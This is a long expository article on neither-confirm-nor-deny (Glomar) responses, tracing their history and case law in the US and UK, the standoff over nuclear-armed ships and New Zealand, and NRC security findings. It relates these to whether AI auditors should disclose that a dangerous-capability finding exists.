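# Neither-confirm-nor-deny responses and concealing whether a hazard exists

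## What it means to neither confirm nor deny

A neither-confirm-nor-deny (NCND) response is a reply in which someone refuses to say whether the thing asked about exists. Governments give such replies about spy programs, police files and weapons. In the United States, the best-known form is the Glomar response, named after a ship. Federal agencies give it in reply to requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets anyone ask for government records.

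### The Hughes Glomar Explorer

In March 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying three nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific, about 1,500 miles northwest of Hawaii. The Soviet navy searched for it and gave up. American intelligence found the wreck more than three miles down, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) decided to lift it with a giant claw hung from a ship built for the job. As a cover story, the billionaire Howard Hughes announced that his ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer ("Glomar" is short for Global Marine), would mine manganese from the seabed. According to the CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN*, the ship reached the site on July 4, 1974 and worked there for more than a month, while Soviet vessels watched for much of that time. The submarine broke apart a third of the way up, and the crew recovered only a piece of it.

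The cover story failed after thieves broke into the offices of one of Hughes's companies in June 1974 and took a document that linked him to the CIA and the ship. The police search for the document started rumors among reporters, and the CIA's director, William Colby, asked editors to hold the story. According to the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Phillippi v. C.I.A.* (1981), he had in mind a precedent from the Second World War, when the Chicago Tribune revealed that the United States had broken the Japanese naval code and Japan failed to act on the report. Many news organizations agreed to wait until somebody else published, which the columnist Jack Anderson did on March 18, 1975.

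The next day President Ford's advisers argued over what to say, according to a record of the meeting described by the National Security Archive (2012), a private research group that collects declassified documents. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, wanted to confirm the story, which he considered "a major American accomplishment." Colby disagreed. He remembered that a summit with the Soviets had collapsed in 1960 after President Eisenhower took responsibility for the U-2 spy flights, and he did not want to force Moscow to respond. Colby's view prevailed. Soviet officials could already read the story in American newspapers, so by this point he was guarding against an official admission more than against a leak.

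Harriet Ann Phillippi, a Washington correspondent for Rolling Stone, filed a FOIA request for all records of CIA attempts to persuade journalists not to report on the ship. The agency replied on May 21, 1975, that government involvement "can neither be confirmed nor denied," and that the existence or non-existence of records showing a CIA connection was itself classified. The reply is quoted in the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976). A more famous version of the response includes the words "hypothetically, if such information were to exist." *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from the Office of Government Information Services, the federal FOIA ombudsman, cites the 1976 opinion for that wording, but the opinion does not contain it.

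The phrase is older than the CIA. The word history *neither confirm nor deny / Glomar response* (2019) traces it to the Baltimore Sun in August 1840. Langbart (2024), in *"Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Before the Glomar Explorer*, found that the government was using the idea by June 1878, when Secretary of State William Evarts ordered his staff not to give outsiders either affirmative or negative replies about the department's business. The 1975 use was new because it answered a request made under a law that normally requires an agency to reveal whether it has the records.

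### Existence secrets and content secrets

*[We] Can Neither Confirm nor Deny the Existence or Nonexistence of Records* (Wessler, 2010) describes three ordinary outcomes of a FOIA request. The agency releases the records, says it has none, or says it has some that the law exempts from release. Each response reveals whether the records exist. That does no harm when the agency is protecting a *content secret*, which concerns the details of something people already know exists, but it discloses an *existence secret*, which concerns whether the thing exists at all.

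Suppose the CIA had sent Phillippi a single memorandum about its calls to editors, with every line blacked out. She would still have learned that the CIA cared enough about a supposed mining ship to pressure the press, which was the secret. Redaction could not have hidden this, because the memorandum's existence revealed it. According to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. CIA*, a summary of a much later lawsuit, admitting that records existed in the original case would have tied the ship to the agency. If the CIA had had nothing to do with the ship, saying so would have told Moscow to look elsewhere.

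In the 1976 opinion, Judge J. Skelly Wright compared the case to Phillippi asking to see a document that read either "Yes, we have records" on the subject or "No," and the agency refusing to show it. Because such a document would contain only a yes or a no, the agency could not redact part of the answer and release the rest.

The Office of Government Information Services explains that an agency ordinarily gives this reply without searching its files, because the purpose is to conceal whether the records exist. Sometimes an agency splits a request, reporting what it found in its open files while refusing to say anything about the classified ones. Agencies also use the reply in matters unrelated to spying. If someone asks for the investigative file on a neighbor whom nobody publicly suspects of a crime, even a fully blacked-out file would identify the neighbor as a suspect, just as a readable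 one would.

An agency that stops concealing whether documents exist can still conceal what they say, as the CIA did in Phillippi's case. The appeals court sent the case back in 1976 because the CIA had not first defended its refusal as fully as it could in public. In May 1977 the new Carter administration dropped the refusal and acknowledged that the CIA was responsible for the project and that its officials had tried to dissuade the press from reporting on it. The agency admitted to having 154 documents. It released 16 in full and 134 with deletions, and withheld 4 entirely. The two sides then fought over ordinary redactions, and the CIA won in 1981 because the missing passages might have revealed the project's purpose and how well it had gone. Phillippi got confirmation that the documents existed, but not much more. According to the National Security Archive, an agency that loses a Glomar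 fight often admits that the documents exist and then withholds them. The Moscow Times' *CIA Admits Cold War Salvage of Soviet Nuclear Sub* reported that the CIA took more than thirty years to release even a censored internal history of the operation.

### Other ways of not answering

A neither-confirm-nor-deny reply differs from a non-denial denial, although Radiolab's *Neither Confirm Nor Deny* (2014) calls it "the perfect non-denial denial." The differences show up in five replies the CIA could have given in the spring of 1975 if asked whether it had records about the Glomar Explorer.

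| Kind of reply | What the CIA might have sent | What the listener learns | Has the speaker lied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False denial | "We have no such records." | Nothing true; the listener comes away with a false belief | Yes |
| Non-denial denial | "Public listings show a research ship that belongs to the Summa Corporation." | A true fact that does not answer the question, and probably a false impression | Not on the usual definition, though the speaker means to mislead |
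| No comment | "No comment." | That the speaker won't talk, for whatever reason | No |
| Redaction | A memorandum with every line blacked out | That the records exist | No |
| NCND | "We can neither confirm nor deny that such records exist." | That the speaker objects to giving a yes or a no | Not about the records |

The last column depends on what counts as lying, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* notes that philosophers have no universally accepted definition. Under the most common one it gives, a lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive the hearer about it. Hughes's mining announcement clearly fits this definition, but the remark about the Summa Corporation does not, because public listings did describe the ship that way. Many people think misleading with true words is morally better than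 lying, but plenty of others see little difference.

NCND differs from the non-denial denial because the speaker is open about not answering. *Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation (1998)* distinguishes opting out, where the speaker plainly declines to answer, from evasion, where the lack of an answer is not obvious. Before the 1997 British election, Tony Blair was asked whether Labour would introduce university tuition fees. He evaded the question by replying that Labour had "no plans" to do so, which sounded like a no but left every option open. Such an evasion works only if the listener doesn't notice it, whereas someone who hears "neither confirm nor deny" knows that the question has not been answered.

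"Neither confirm nor deny" is closer to "no comment", and newspapers have long used the two phrases interchangeably. In 1911, for example, the Boston and Maine Railroad would "neither confirm nor deny" reports about its future plans, presumably because it didn't want to discuss them. An agency that gives a Glomar response also claims that a truthful yes or no would itself cause a harm that the law recognizes, and a requester can challenge that claim in court. An official who writes that an answer would damage national security, while believing that it would only embarrass the agency, is lying about the reason for the refusal, even though the response says nothing false about the records.

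By most accounts the reply's inventor was trying to be honest. The ACLU, the American civil liberties group, credits a CIA lawyer with the cover name Walt Logan, who wanted to keep the mission secret without lying outright. Julia Barton, who reported the Radiolab story, wrote in Life of the Law's *Truths Behind "Neither Confirm Nor Deny"* (2014) that the reply came out of a struggle "to tell the truth under difficult circumstances." That seems fair to the lawyer but a little generous to the agency, which had arranged the mining story. The listener may also learn more than the table suggests, because an NCND reply hides the answer only if the agency gives it every time, including when the files are empty.

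### Deep and shallow secrets

People can request information only if they know enough to ask for it. In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), an article on government secrecy, the legal scholar David Pozen considers what happens when nobody does. He builds on the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele's 1988 distinction between shallow and deep secrets. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed-door meeting about her performance, but not what anyone said there, the secret is shallow, whereas it is deep if she has no idea that the meeting took place.

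Pozen adapts this to governments. A state secret is deep when a small group of similarly placed officials hides its existence, so that outsiders cannot learn of it, check it or influence what the officials do with it. It is shallow when ordinary citizens understand that the government is withholding something and can roughly estimate what. Most secrets fall between the two, depending on how many people know that something is hidden, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how early they find out. For example, if CIA officers plotting an assassination tell a handful of Justice Department lawyers, the secret becomes much shallower even though only a few more people know it, because lawyers whose first job is to enforce the law may well try to stop the plot.

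FOIA can do little about deep secrets, because a request must describe the records it seeks, and people cannot describe the records of a program they have never imagined. Lawsuits have the same weakness. Pozen suspects that laws like FOIA may even push officials toward deeper secrecy, since that would shield their records from requests.

An NCND reply falls between deep and shallow secrecy. The secret is no longer fully deep, because the requester has already thought of the question, but it isn't fully shallow either, because she cannot tell whether the agency is withholding anything. The Glomar project moved most of the way from deep to shallow. The American public knew nothing of it until the rumors of late 1974, and by 1977 it was a shallow secret with a known number of documents. When the CIA answered Phillippi, the project was already close to what Pozen calls an open secret, something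 that everyone knows but the government will not substantiate. The same reply would have hidden far more a year earlier, when an outsider could only have guessed that the project existed.

Depth also depends on how broadly one describes the secret. Pozen observes that during the Second World War everyone assumed the American government was developing weapons, but hardly anyone could have guessed that one of them was nuclear. The bomb program was therefore a shallow secret if described as a weapons program, but a deep one if described as a nuclear weapons program.

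### What AI auditors look for

The same kind of question now comes up about artificial intelligence. Before and after releasing a powerful AI model, developers have people test whether it could help someone do great harm. An *AI auditor* is a person or body outside the developer's model team that examines a model, or the developer's safety practices, and reports on them. Some auditors work for government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, some for non-profits such as METR, and some for companies the developer hires. One auditor may get little more than the product customers use, while another gets a version with the safeguards switched off, usually under a confidentiality agreement.

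A dangerous capability test measures what a model could do for a user with bad intentions, or on its own if it misbehaved. The tester picks a harm, breaks it into steps and builds tasks that stand in for those steps. Cyberattacks can be tested fairly directly, by setting up a practice network with planted flaws and seeing how far the model gets in breaking into it. Nobody wants a realistic rehearsal of a biological attack, so the tester uses substitutes, such as expert-level questions about laboratory problems, or a trial in which novices attempt a harmless procedure with or without the model's help. The tester then compares the results with a baseline, perhaps a human expert or last year's model. Testers spend much of their effort drawing out the model's best performance, because a model that refuses or lacks the right tools will look safer than it is.

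A *dangerous capability finding* is a judgment, based on test scores, that a model can give serious help with severe harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, at which the developer promises stronger safeguards, such as tighter security against theft of the model, filters on what it will answer, or a delayed release.

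As with the bomb, it matters which fact we call the secret. It is no secret that large developers test models for help with biological weapons, but it might be a secret that a particular auditor tested a particular model last month. Whether the auditor reached a finding and what the model did, step by step, are two further facts. The steps are a content secret on anyone's account, and an auditor can redact them. Suppose an auditor announces that a new model gives serious help with a biological weapon and redacts every detail of how. A reader who wants such a weapon has no recipe but now knows that the help is available. Is that fact alone useful to such a reader, as a redacted CIA memorandum would have been to Moscow, and can a dangerous capability finding therefore be an existence secret?

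## When US courts accept a Glomar response

A US agency that wants to hide whether records exist must be ready to persuade a judge that answering yes or no would do harm. Agencies ordinarily use FOIA's nine exemptions to withhold what records say, not to hide that they exist. Chief Judge Merrick Garland treated the Glomar response as an exception to that rule in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency*, his 2013 opinion for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that has decided the leading cases. According to FindLaw's text of the opinion, courts permit the response only when the answer would itself "cause harm cognizable under an FOIA exception."

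### What the agency has to prove

"Cognizable" harm is harm that one of the exemptions covers, so embarrassment doesn't count. Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, and officials may classify a fact only if they could reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security in a way they can identify or describe. Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps secret, and an agency can meet it more easily. The CIA cites the National Security Act, which protects intelligence "sources and methods," and then has to show only that a yes or no answer would reveal a source or method, not how much damage would follow.

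Courts look more closely at Glomar responses based on the privacy exemptions, because they weigh the privacy at stake against the public interest in disclosure. FOIA Advisor's digest *Court opinions* (2026) describes a February 2026 case in which a journalist had asked about the FBI's alleged impersonation of the media. The FBI refused on privacy grounds to confirm or deny that it had certain records, including any that mentioned "Brent Tyler," a pseudonym for an FBI employee. The judge found the blanket refusal unjustified because a made-up person has no privacy interest.

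In an ordinary FOIA lawsuit, the agency defends its exemptions with a *Vaughn index*, which lists each withheld document and the reason for withholding it. Phillippi asked for one in her lawsuit over the Glomar Explorer, but any index, even an empty one, would have revealed whether the documents existed, which the agency refused to confirm or deny. The D.C. Circuit reasoned in 1976 that this refusal also left the judge with no documents to examine, only the affidavits in which officials explained it. The trial court had relied on two affidavits that Phillippi's lawyers could not read, one classified secret and the other top secret.

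The appeals court accepted that a judge might have to read secret affidavits, but only after a public stage. The agency must first file a public affidavit that explains its refusal "in as much detail as is possible." The requester may then challenge it and seek further evidence where the agency's position is unclear. The court wanted this stage to partly make up for the lack of an opposing party to look for flaws in what the judge reads alone. If the refusal fails, the agency must produce the index.

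An agency doesn't have to search its files before giving a Glomar response, so a judge may uphold the response when nobody in the case knows whether the requested records exist. Judge Patricia Millett reaffirmed that no search is required in *Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability v. United States Department of Justice* (2025), rejecting a requester's argument that FOIA requires one.

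The standard of proof is low. Courts want "reasonably specific detail," and they check the record for contrary evidence and signs of bad faith. The agency's justification need only be "logical" or "plausible," which is a much weaker standard than probable. *Glomar*, a guide for requesters from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, cites *Gardels v. CIA* (1982), under which a court need not fully agree with the agency's estimate of the harm, so long as the agency's judgment "objectively survives the test of reasonableness, good faith, specificity, and plausibility."

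### What an adversary could learn from a series of answers

*Gardels* is also the classic case on why a single harmless-looking answer can matter. Nathan Gardels asked the CIA about its contacts with the University of California. The agency disclosed some open contacts but would not say whether there had been covert ones. If it answered for California, it could hardly refuse to answer for Michigan or Yale, and a foreign intelligence service could combine the answers to learn which campuses to watch and which to ignore.

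Courts still accept this reasoning. In a case Millett's court decided in July 2025, a privacy group had asked six agencies for surveillance records on forty-eight named people, all current or former members of the congressional intelligence committees. The National Security Agency's affidavit gave an example in which the agency truthfully says it has nothing on Persons A and B, but says only that it cannot respond about Person C. Anyone comparing the replies would conclude that C is or was a target, was in touch with one, or was the subject of a message the agency collected. People in contact with A and B would learn that those conversations are secure. An adversary who kept asking could learn which people and channels are safe to use.

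This argument is hard to fault when an agency gets many similar questions. But an agency can also use it for almost any question about a person by presenting that question as the first of a series. The main limit on the argument is what the agency has already said in public.

### Official acknowledgment

An agency cannot claim that confirming a fact would do harm once it has itself publicly confirmed that fact. Under the doctrine of *official acknowledgment*, that admission defeats its Glomar response. In *Connell v. Central Intelligence Agency*, Judge Bradley Garcia (2024) set out the three conditions, which go back to *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990). The public information must match the information requested, be as specific, and have come out through an official and documented disclosure.

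A prior disclosure can defeat a Glomar response if it confirms that the records exist, even if it reveals none of their contents. *Wolf v. CIA* (2007) shows how little the requester may gain. Wolf wanted CIA records about a particular foreign national, and a former CIA director had referred to some of them in testimony to Congress. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the court held the agency to that testimony, so it had to acknowledge the records the director had mentioned but, as Garcia notes, not any others.

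The third condition is the strictest, because only the agency itself, or someone who speaks for its parent body, can make an official disclosure. In *Frugone v. CIA* (1999), the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, had stated that the CIA maintained the personnel records, but the court still let the CIA refuse to confirm or deny this. The court held that other agencies could not force those responsible for national security to make a disclosure. It also reasoned that people may suspect another agency of being mistaken, whereas confirmation by the CIA would remove any doubt. William Colby had drawn the same distinction over the Glomar Explorer in 1975.

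The FBI, the State Department and Congress cannot acknowledge information on the CIA's behalf. In *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. CIA*, the requesters wanted to know whether four intelligence agencies had known beforehand of a threat to the life of Jamal Khashoggi, the murdered Saudi journalist. The court held that the State Department could not make an acknowledgment for those agencies. The rule is looser within a single department. A federal prosecutor's release of documents once defeated a Glomar response by the Drug Enforcement Administration because both belong to the Justice Department.

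A public statement by a president or his authorized representatives can defeat any agency's Glomar response, but only if it is specific. The Reporters Committee describes two New York rulings from 2018 with opposite outcomes. In one, the ACLU defeated a Glomar response because Sean Spicer, President Trump's press secretary, had spoken about the CIA's intelligence role in a raid in Yemen. In the other, the court upheld a Glomar response despite Trump's tweets about Syrian rebels, because he had not unambiguously said that there was a program to arm and train them.

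### Drone strikes and Camp 7

In January 2010 the ACLU asked the CIA for records about targeted killings by drone, whether by the CIA or the armed forces. The agency refused to confirm or deny that it had any. According to its affidavit, an answer would reveal whether the CIA was involved in drone strikes or at least had "an intelligence interest" in them.

Garland's court first reasoned that confirming the records existed would show only that the CIA was interested in drone strikes. The request also covered the military's drones, so the agency could have such records without flying any drones itself. By then, its interest was no secret. President Obama had discussed the strikes on a live internet forum. His counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, had confirmed them in a speech and said that officials drew on "the full range of our intelligence capabilities" in deciding on them. Leon Panetta,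 the CIA's director, had told an audience in 2009 that the strikes in Pakistan were very precise and "the only game in town" against al-Qaeda's leaders.

None of these officials had said that the CIA had documents, but the judges refused to believe that Panetta could vouch for the precision of the strikes if his agency had no documents about them. They would not endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible." The CIA had by then admitted in a separate lawsuit in New York that it had some records of this kind, which probably weakened its position.

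The ruling sent the case back to the trial court, where the CIA could still claim exemptions for everything in the documents. In New York, the CIA had already proposed a "no number, no list" response, in which an agency admits that records exist but declines to count or describe them. Garland thought this response might sometimes be legitimate where a Glomar response is not. The Department of Justice's *James Madison Project v. CIA* (2025), a summary of an August 2025 ruling, describes the CIA giving this response about the intelligence behind its assessment of the unexplained illnesses called Havana syndrome.

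James Connell seemed to have better evidence than the ACLU. He represents one of fourteen prisoners who arrived at Guantánamo Bay from CIA custody in September 2006, and he wanted to know how much control the agency had kept over Camp 7, a part of the base. The Senate intelligence committee, which had read CIA documents, reported in 2014 that the prisoners "remained under the operational control of the CIA." The CIA had commented on the committee's draft and taken part in the review that cleared its summary for release. When Connell requested records of that control, the agency searched material it had already released or gathered for possible release. It found three documents, gave him two with redactions, and refused to confirm or deny that it had any records with a classified connection to the subject.

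Garcia and his colleagues ruled for the CIA. The committee's sentence could not count as an acknowledgment by the CIA because it came from Congress, and the agency's comments on the draft did not change that. The two released documents came from the CIA but didn't match the request. One concerned the CIA director's visit to the base, and the other was an agreement that put the prisoners under the "exclusive responsibility and control" of the secretary of defense.

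Connell also argued that other people's statements, even if they could not waive the CIA's secret, were evidence that made it implausible that the agency had nothing more. The court refused to weigh them. It reasoned that doing so would let a requester who failed the acknowledgment test reintroduce the same statements as part of a different argument, making *Frugone* meaningless. The court conceded that the CIA's affidavit could have been more detailed, but Connell had not challenged the affidavit itself.

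In 2013 the judges drew a common-sense inference from what officials had said, but in 2024 they declined to draw one. The main difference was who had spoken. Garcia explained that official statements can undermine an agency's justification even when they don't match the request exactly, but unofficial statements cannot, however credible they are. The rule is clear, but it is an odd way to judge what is plausible, because a Senate committee that has read the CIA's own papers is a more reliable source than most. The CIA's best answer is that the test concerns the harm from its own confirmation, which might still give a foreign government certainty where the Senate report had left only a strong suspicion.

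Other judges have been more willing to consider outside evidence. In *Florez v. CIA* (2016), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighboring states, found FBI disclosures relevant to a CIA refusal and told the trial judge to consider them. In *Connell v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2024), the ACLU of the District of Columbia asked the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement. The Court declined on June 30, 2025, according to the ACLU of D.C., so whether courts consider such evidence still depends on where the requester sues.

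### Rulings from 2025 and 2026

Three weeks later Millett's decision made refusals a little safer for agencies. The privacy group had argued that its request must also cover harmless policy papers, such as a guide to "unmasking" members of Congress (revealing their names where an intelligence report has hidden them). The agencies could admit having such papers without endangering anyone. The court said the group had asked only about forty-eight named people. In January 2026, FOIA Advisor reports, a trial judge refused to apply the decision to another of the group's lawsuits because the requests differed in scope. Requesters probably do better to ask broadly, as the ACLU did about drones, so that confirming the records exist reveals little.

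Millett's court also held that an official can classify the fact that records do or do not exist without first setting a declassification date. Such a fact may exist only in an official's judgment, so there may be nothing to stamp. *FOIA and Classification Procedures* (2025), a post on the law blog Notice & Comment, calls the result sensible but points out that declassification dates prompt officials to release information on time, which they often fail to do.

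Leslie James Pickering, who runs a bookstore in Buffalo, has done better so far. He believes the CIA spied on him for his political activism, and he has a heavily redacted FBI form from July 2001 that still shows a mention of the CIA. In *Pickering v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York, Judge Geoffrey Crawford ruled in January that the form did not count as an acknowledgment by the CIA, because the FBI had released it. He also found the CIA's affidavit detailed enough. But the president's order on classification forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, so Crawford ordered the agency to let him read the whole form in private before he ruled on the response. In March he refused the CIA's request to reconsider, but he changed the procedure so that his review would not itself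 reveal whether the CIA had records on Pickering.

Judges upheld other refusals during the same months, including several by the FBI in a case brought by a man seeking records about himself. In March 2026 another judge found no proof that the Justice Department had a broad, unlawful policy of giving Glomar responses about investigations of third parties, but did notice practices in the FBI and the department's Criminal Division that may have been wrong.

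A Glomar response can also arrive late. The research group U.S. Right to Know complained to a court in August that the CIA had received its request by January (USRTK, 2026). The group says the agency spent months disputing whether the request was properly filed, then sent a Glomar response on August 14.

### How far judges should defer

The ACLU of D.C. objects that a Glomar response ends a request without the agency having to explain why any document's contents should be secret. That makes it tempting to abuse, and the group believes the CIA is using it more and more. The ACLU's *Appeals Court Allows CIA to Continue Abusing Glomar Responses to Evade Accountability* calls the agency's claims in *Connell* absurd. Some judges share this worry. In 2005 Judge Alvin Hellerstein warned that Glomar responses encourage officials to keep secret what the public already knows, or what is "more embarrassing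 than revelatory of intelligence sources or methods." He wrote in the same opinion that courts generally respect the CIA's right to give Glomar responses.

The defenders reply that judges are badly placed to estimate how much a disclosure would harm intelligence work. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985) the Supreme Court observed that intelligence officials know "the whole picture" and judges do not. A fact that looks trivial to a judge may be the one missing for someone who already knows the rest. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, concurring in *Connell*, wrote that the law entrusts this assessment to the head of the CIA, and that a further disclosure can do damage even when the information is already public. Judge George MacKinnon had gone further in his 1976 dissent in Phillippi's case. He thought the CIA needed only to cite the statute that protects the functions of its staff, and that demanding an elaborate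 affidavit wasted effort.

The defenders are right that a judge can't easily tell whether a foreign service would change its plans on learning that the CIA has a file on someone. But judges can tell whether a fact is already public and how good the source is, and Garland's court did that sort of work without trouble. *Connell* largely takes this second question away from judges, although they don't need to understand espionage to answer it.

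The rules also give agencies an odd incentive to admit nothing, provided they can plausibly argue that the existence of records is secret. Ginsburg points out in a concurrence that an agency needs a "particularly persuasive affidavit" to give a "no number, no list" response, which admits that it has records, while a Glomar response has to meet only the ordinary standard. Crawford considers that independent review by judges reduces the danger Hellerstein described, but it does so only to the extent that they look beyond the affidavit, as he decided to do.

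### Auditors outside the act

None of this law binds a private AI auditor, because FOIA applies only to federal agencies. A non-profit such as METR has no duty under FOIA to answer a stranger's question about its findings, so it needs no exemption to stay silent. The act does not cover every government auditor either. In January 2026, according to FOIA Advisor, a judge held that it does not apply to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, because the office belongs to the legislative branch.

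If an auditor sent its report to a federal agency, people could request the agency's copy under the act. The agency might still withhold it as confidential business information. In March 2026 a judge let the federal road-safety regulator withhold Tesla's written accounts of crashes on that ground.

The Glomar test is therefore only an analogy for private auditors. They could adopt its first requirement by refusing to answer only when they can explain why a bare yes or no would do harm, and they could publish that explanation in as much detail as possible. But a requester who doubted the explanation could not use FOIA to have a judge read the unpublished part and order an answer.

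## How governments and safety regulators handle the existence of a hazard

### Britain's duty to confirm or deny

American judges worked out the rules for Glomar responses because FOIA doesn't mention them, whereas Britain's Parliament wrote rules for the equivalent into the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Under that act, a person who asks a public authority for information has a right to learn whether the authority holds it and a separate right to receive it. The act calls the authority's obligation under the first right the *duty to confirm or deny*. Almost every exemption has two parts, one for each right, so an authority that wants to give an NCND response has to justify that response before considering what it might release. Canada's Access to Information Act also lets an institution decline to say whether a record exists, and Australia's Freedom of Information Act 1982 allows this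 for a shorter list of subjects, such as national security and law enforcement.

Some of the British exemptions are absolute. For example, if a yes or no would reveal information that came from MI5 or relates to it, the authority can refuse to answer without weighing the public interest. The other exemptions are qualified, so the authority must also show that the public interest in silence outweighs the public interest in knowing whether the information exists. US courts weigh these interests mainly in privacy cases.

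The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which handles complaints under the act, explains in *When to Refuse to Confirm or Deny Holding Information* that an authority applying this test may consider only the effects of confirming or denying that it holds information, not the effects of releasing it. When someone asked for Cabinet records of a decision to begin a military air campaign, the Cabinet Office refused to confirm or deny holding them, arguing that disclosure would damage ministers' collective responsibility for decisions. The Upper Tribunal rejected the refusal in 2016 because that damage would come from publishing the discussion, not from admitting that the Cabinet had discussed the subject.

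The test still leaves room to conceal hazards. Donnie Mackenzie asked the Ministry of Defence for a list of its technologically advanced weapons, and the ministry refused to say whether it had any. A tribunal upheld the refusal in 2014, reasoning that even a "no" would help a hostile power by showing that it needed no countermeasures. In another case, the Cabinet Office would not say whether it held certain information about climate change that its national security planners might have had. It argued that an answer would show how much priority they gave the subject, and so where the country might be weak. The Commissioner agreed that the public had a strong interest in knowing whether the government had treated extreme weather as a security matter, but upheld the refusal. That seems a poor trade-off, because an enemy might take advantage of a flood but couldn't cause one, and the people in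 its path had the most use for the answer.

Like the CIA in *Gardels*, the ICO worries about what people can learn by comparing replies, so it advises authorities to be consistent. That calls for a *uniform reply rule*, under which the authority gives the same NCND reply whether or not the thing exists, so the reply doesn't reveal which is true. British prosecutors follow such a rule for extradition. The journalist Stefania Maurizi asked them for their correspondence with Ecuador and the United States about Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, then sheltering in Ecuador's London embassy. They replied that they never confirm or deny holding information about an extradition until the person is arrested, because an answer could tip off a suspect. Two tribunals sided with the prosecutors.

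A uniform rule can also become an excuse for never answering. The ICO tells authorities not to use NCND "in a blanket fashion" and suggests that they identify in advance which types of information need an NCND response and publish a policy explaining why.

In both Britain and the United States, an authority may also refuse to confirm or deny that it holds information without first checking whether it does, and a credible report from someone else doesn't count as official confirmation. In 2021 the Upper Tribunal let London's police refuse to say whether they held files on a far-right party, even though former police intelligence officers had told the BBC about infiltrating it in the 1970s and 1980s. The CIA won *Connell* on much the same reasoning. A dissatisfied British requester can complain to the Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal, whereas an American has to sue the agency.

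British requesters sometimes win. The campaign group Privacy International (2018) asked police forces for records about IMSI catchers, devices that imitate phone masts to identify nearby phones. The forces lost their claim to NCND for legislation, codes of practice and marketing material, but kept it for internal guidance and purchasing records. In *Department for International Development (Central Government)*, a decision from March 2018, the Commissioner similarly allowed the department to use NCND for one part of a request about cyber-attacks but not the other.

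Two tribunal cases show why it matters whom the silence protects. The Home Office would not say whether it held taxi invoices for asylum seekers at a particular hotel. According to Solicitors Journal's *Williams v Information Commissioner*, the tribunal upheld the refusal because disclosure would probably endanger the people staying there. A hospital trust in Bolton had a weaker case for refusing to confirm outside reviews of its management, because its silence would have kept patients from learning that anyone had thought a review necessary. *NCND for personal data*, a post on the law blog Information Rights and Wrongs, praises a tribunal for firmly rejecting the argument for the trust's refusal, and notes that a trade journal had already covered one of the reviews.

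### Nuclear weapons on visiting ships

The US Navy has hidden whether a hazard is present, whereas the authorities in the British cases were hiding records. Since the late 1950s, American officials have refused to confirm or deny that any particular ship carries nuclear weapons. The military reason was that Soviet planners who couldn't tell which ships were armed with them would have to treat every capable ship as armed, and terrorists wouldn't know where to look for the weapons.

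The policy also let American ships visit countries whose voters didn't want nuclear weapons in their harbors. Japan's government had promised to keep such weapons out. It told the public that no visiting ship could be carrying any, because the United States had never asked permission to bring them in.

New Zealand's Labour Party won the 1984 election after promising to keep out ships that carried nuclear weapons or ran on nuclear power. The United States then proposed a visit by the USS Buchanan, an aging, conventionally powered destroyer that could fire nuclear depth charges. New Zealand officials thought it unlikely that the ship would have any aboard. Prime Minister David Lange's government wanted firmer assurance, which the United States would not give, and New Zealand refused the visit in February 1985.

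The United States cut back military exercises and intelligence sharing. In August 1986 it suspended its commitment to defend New Zealand under ANZUS, the 1951 treaty that joined the two countries with Australia. This was a severe response to a question about one old destroyer, but the Navy was defending its rule of giving the same reply about every ship. An answer about the Buchanan would have broken that rule, and other allies could then have demanded the same assurance.

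New Zealand put the ban into law in 1987 with the New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act. Under the Act, the prime minister may admit a foreign warship only if satisfied that it will not be carrying a nuclear explosive device. The prime minister can rely on New Zealand's own advice and intelligence, so the visiting navy doesn't have to say anything. This didn't satisfy Washington, because if New Zealand let in only ships it believed to be free of nuclear weapons, every permission would amount to a public statement that a named ship carried none.

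The dispute faded because most American warships stopped carrying nuclear weapons. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines, and by July 1992 the Navy had removed them. American officials could then say that surface ships did not generally carry nuclear weapons, while still refusing to discuss individual ships. In November 2016 the destroyer USS Sampson became the first American warship to visit New Zealand in more than thirty years. The prime minister approved the visit after declaring himself satisfied that the ship carried no nuclear weapons, as the act required.

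The Navy had a military reason not to say what its ships carried, and its policy would have been little use if it made exceptions. But an accident in the harbor would have hurt the people of Auckland or Wellington, who could not find out what a ship had on board. They could not make the Navy answer, but their government could keep the ship out, and a FOIA requester has no comparable power.

### Security findings at American nuclear plants

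The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses America's nuclear power plants, has a problem much closer to an AI auditor's. Its inspectors look for weaknesses in a plant's defenses, and reporting that they found one might help an attacker. The agency has changed its policy several times since 2001 and explained why in public documents.

Under its Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC gives most inspection findings a color. Green means very low significance, white low to moderate, yellow substantial and red high. Until 2004 the agency published the security colors alongside the safety ones, so the public could see in 2002 that the Vermont Yankee plant had a yellow security finding. The public description mentioned "response strategy weaknesses" without saying what they were, and added that an NRC specialist had confirmed the measures taken to compensate. According to the Union of Concerned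 Scientists (UCS 2008), a longtime critic of the agency, NRC staff considered whether such entries would help saboteurs when they designed the system around 1999 and again after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and both times concluded that the entries were safe to publish.

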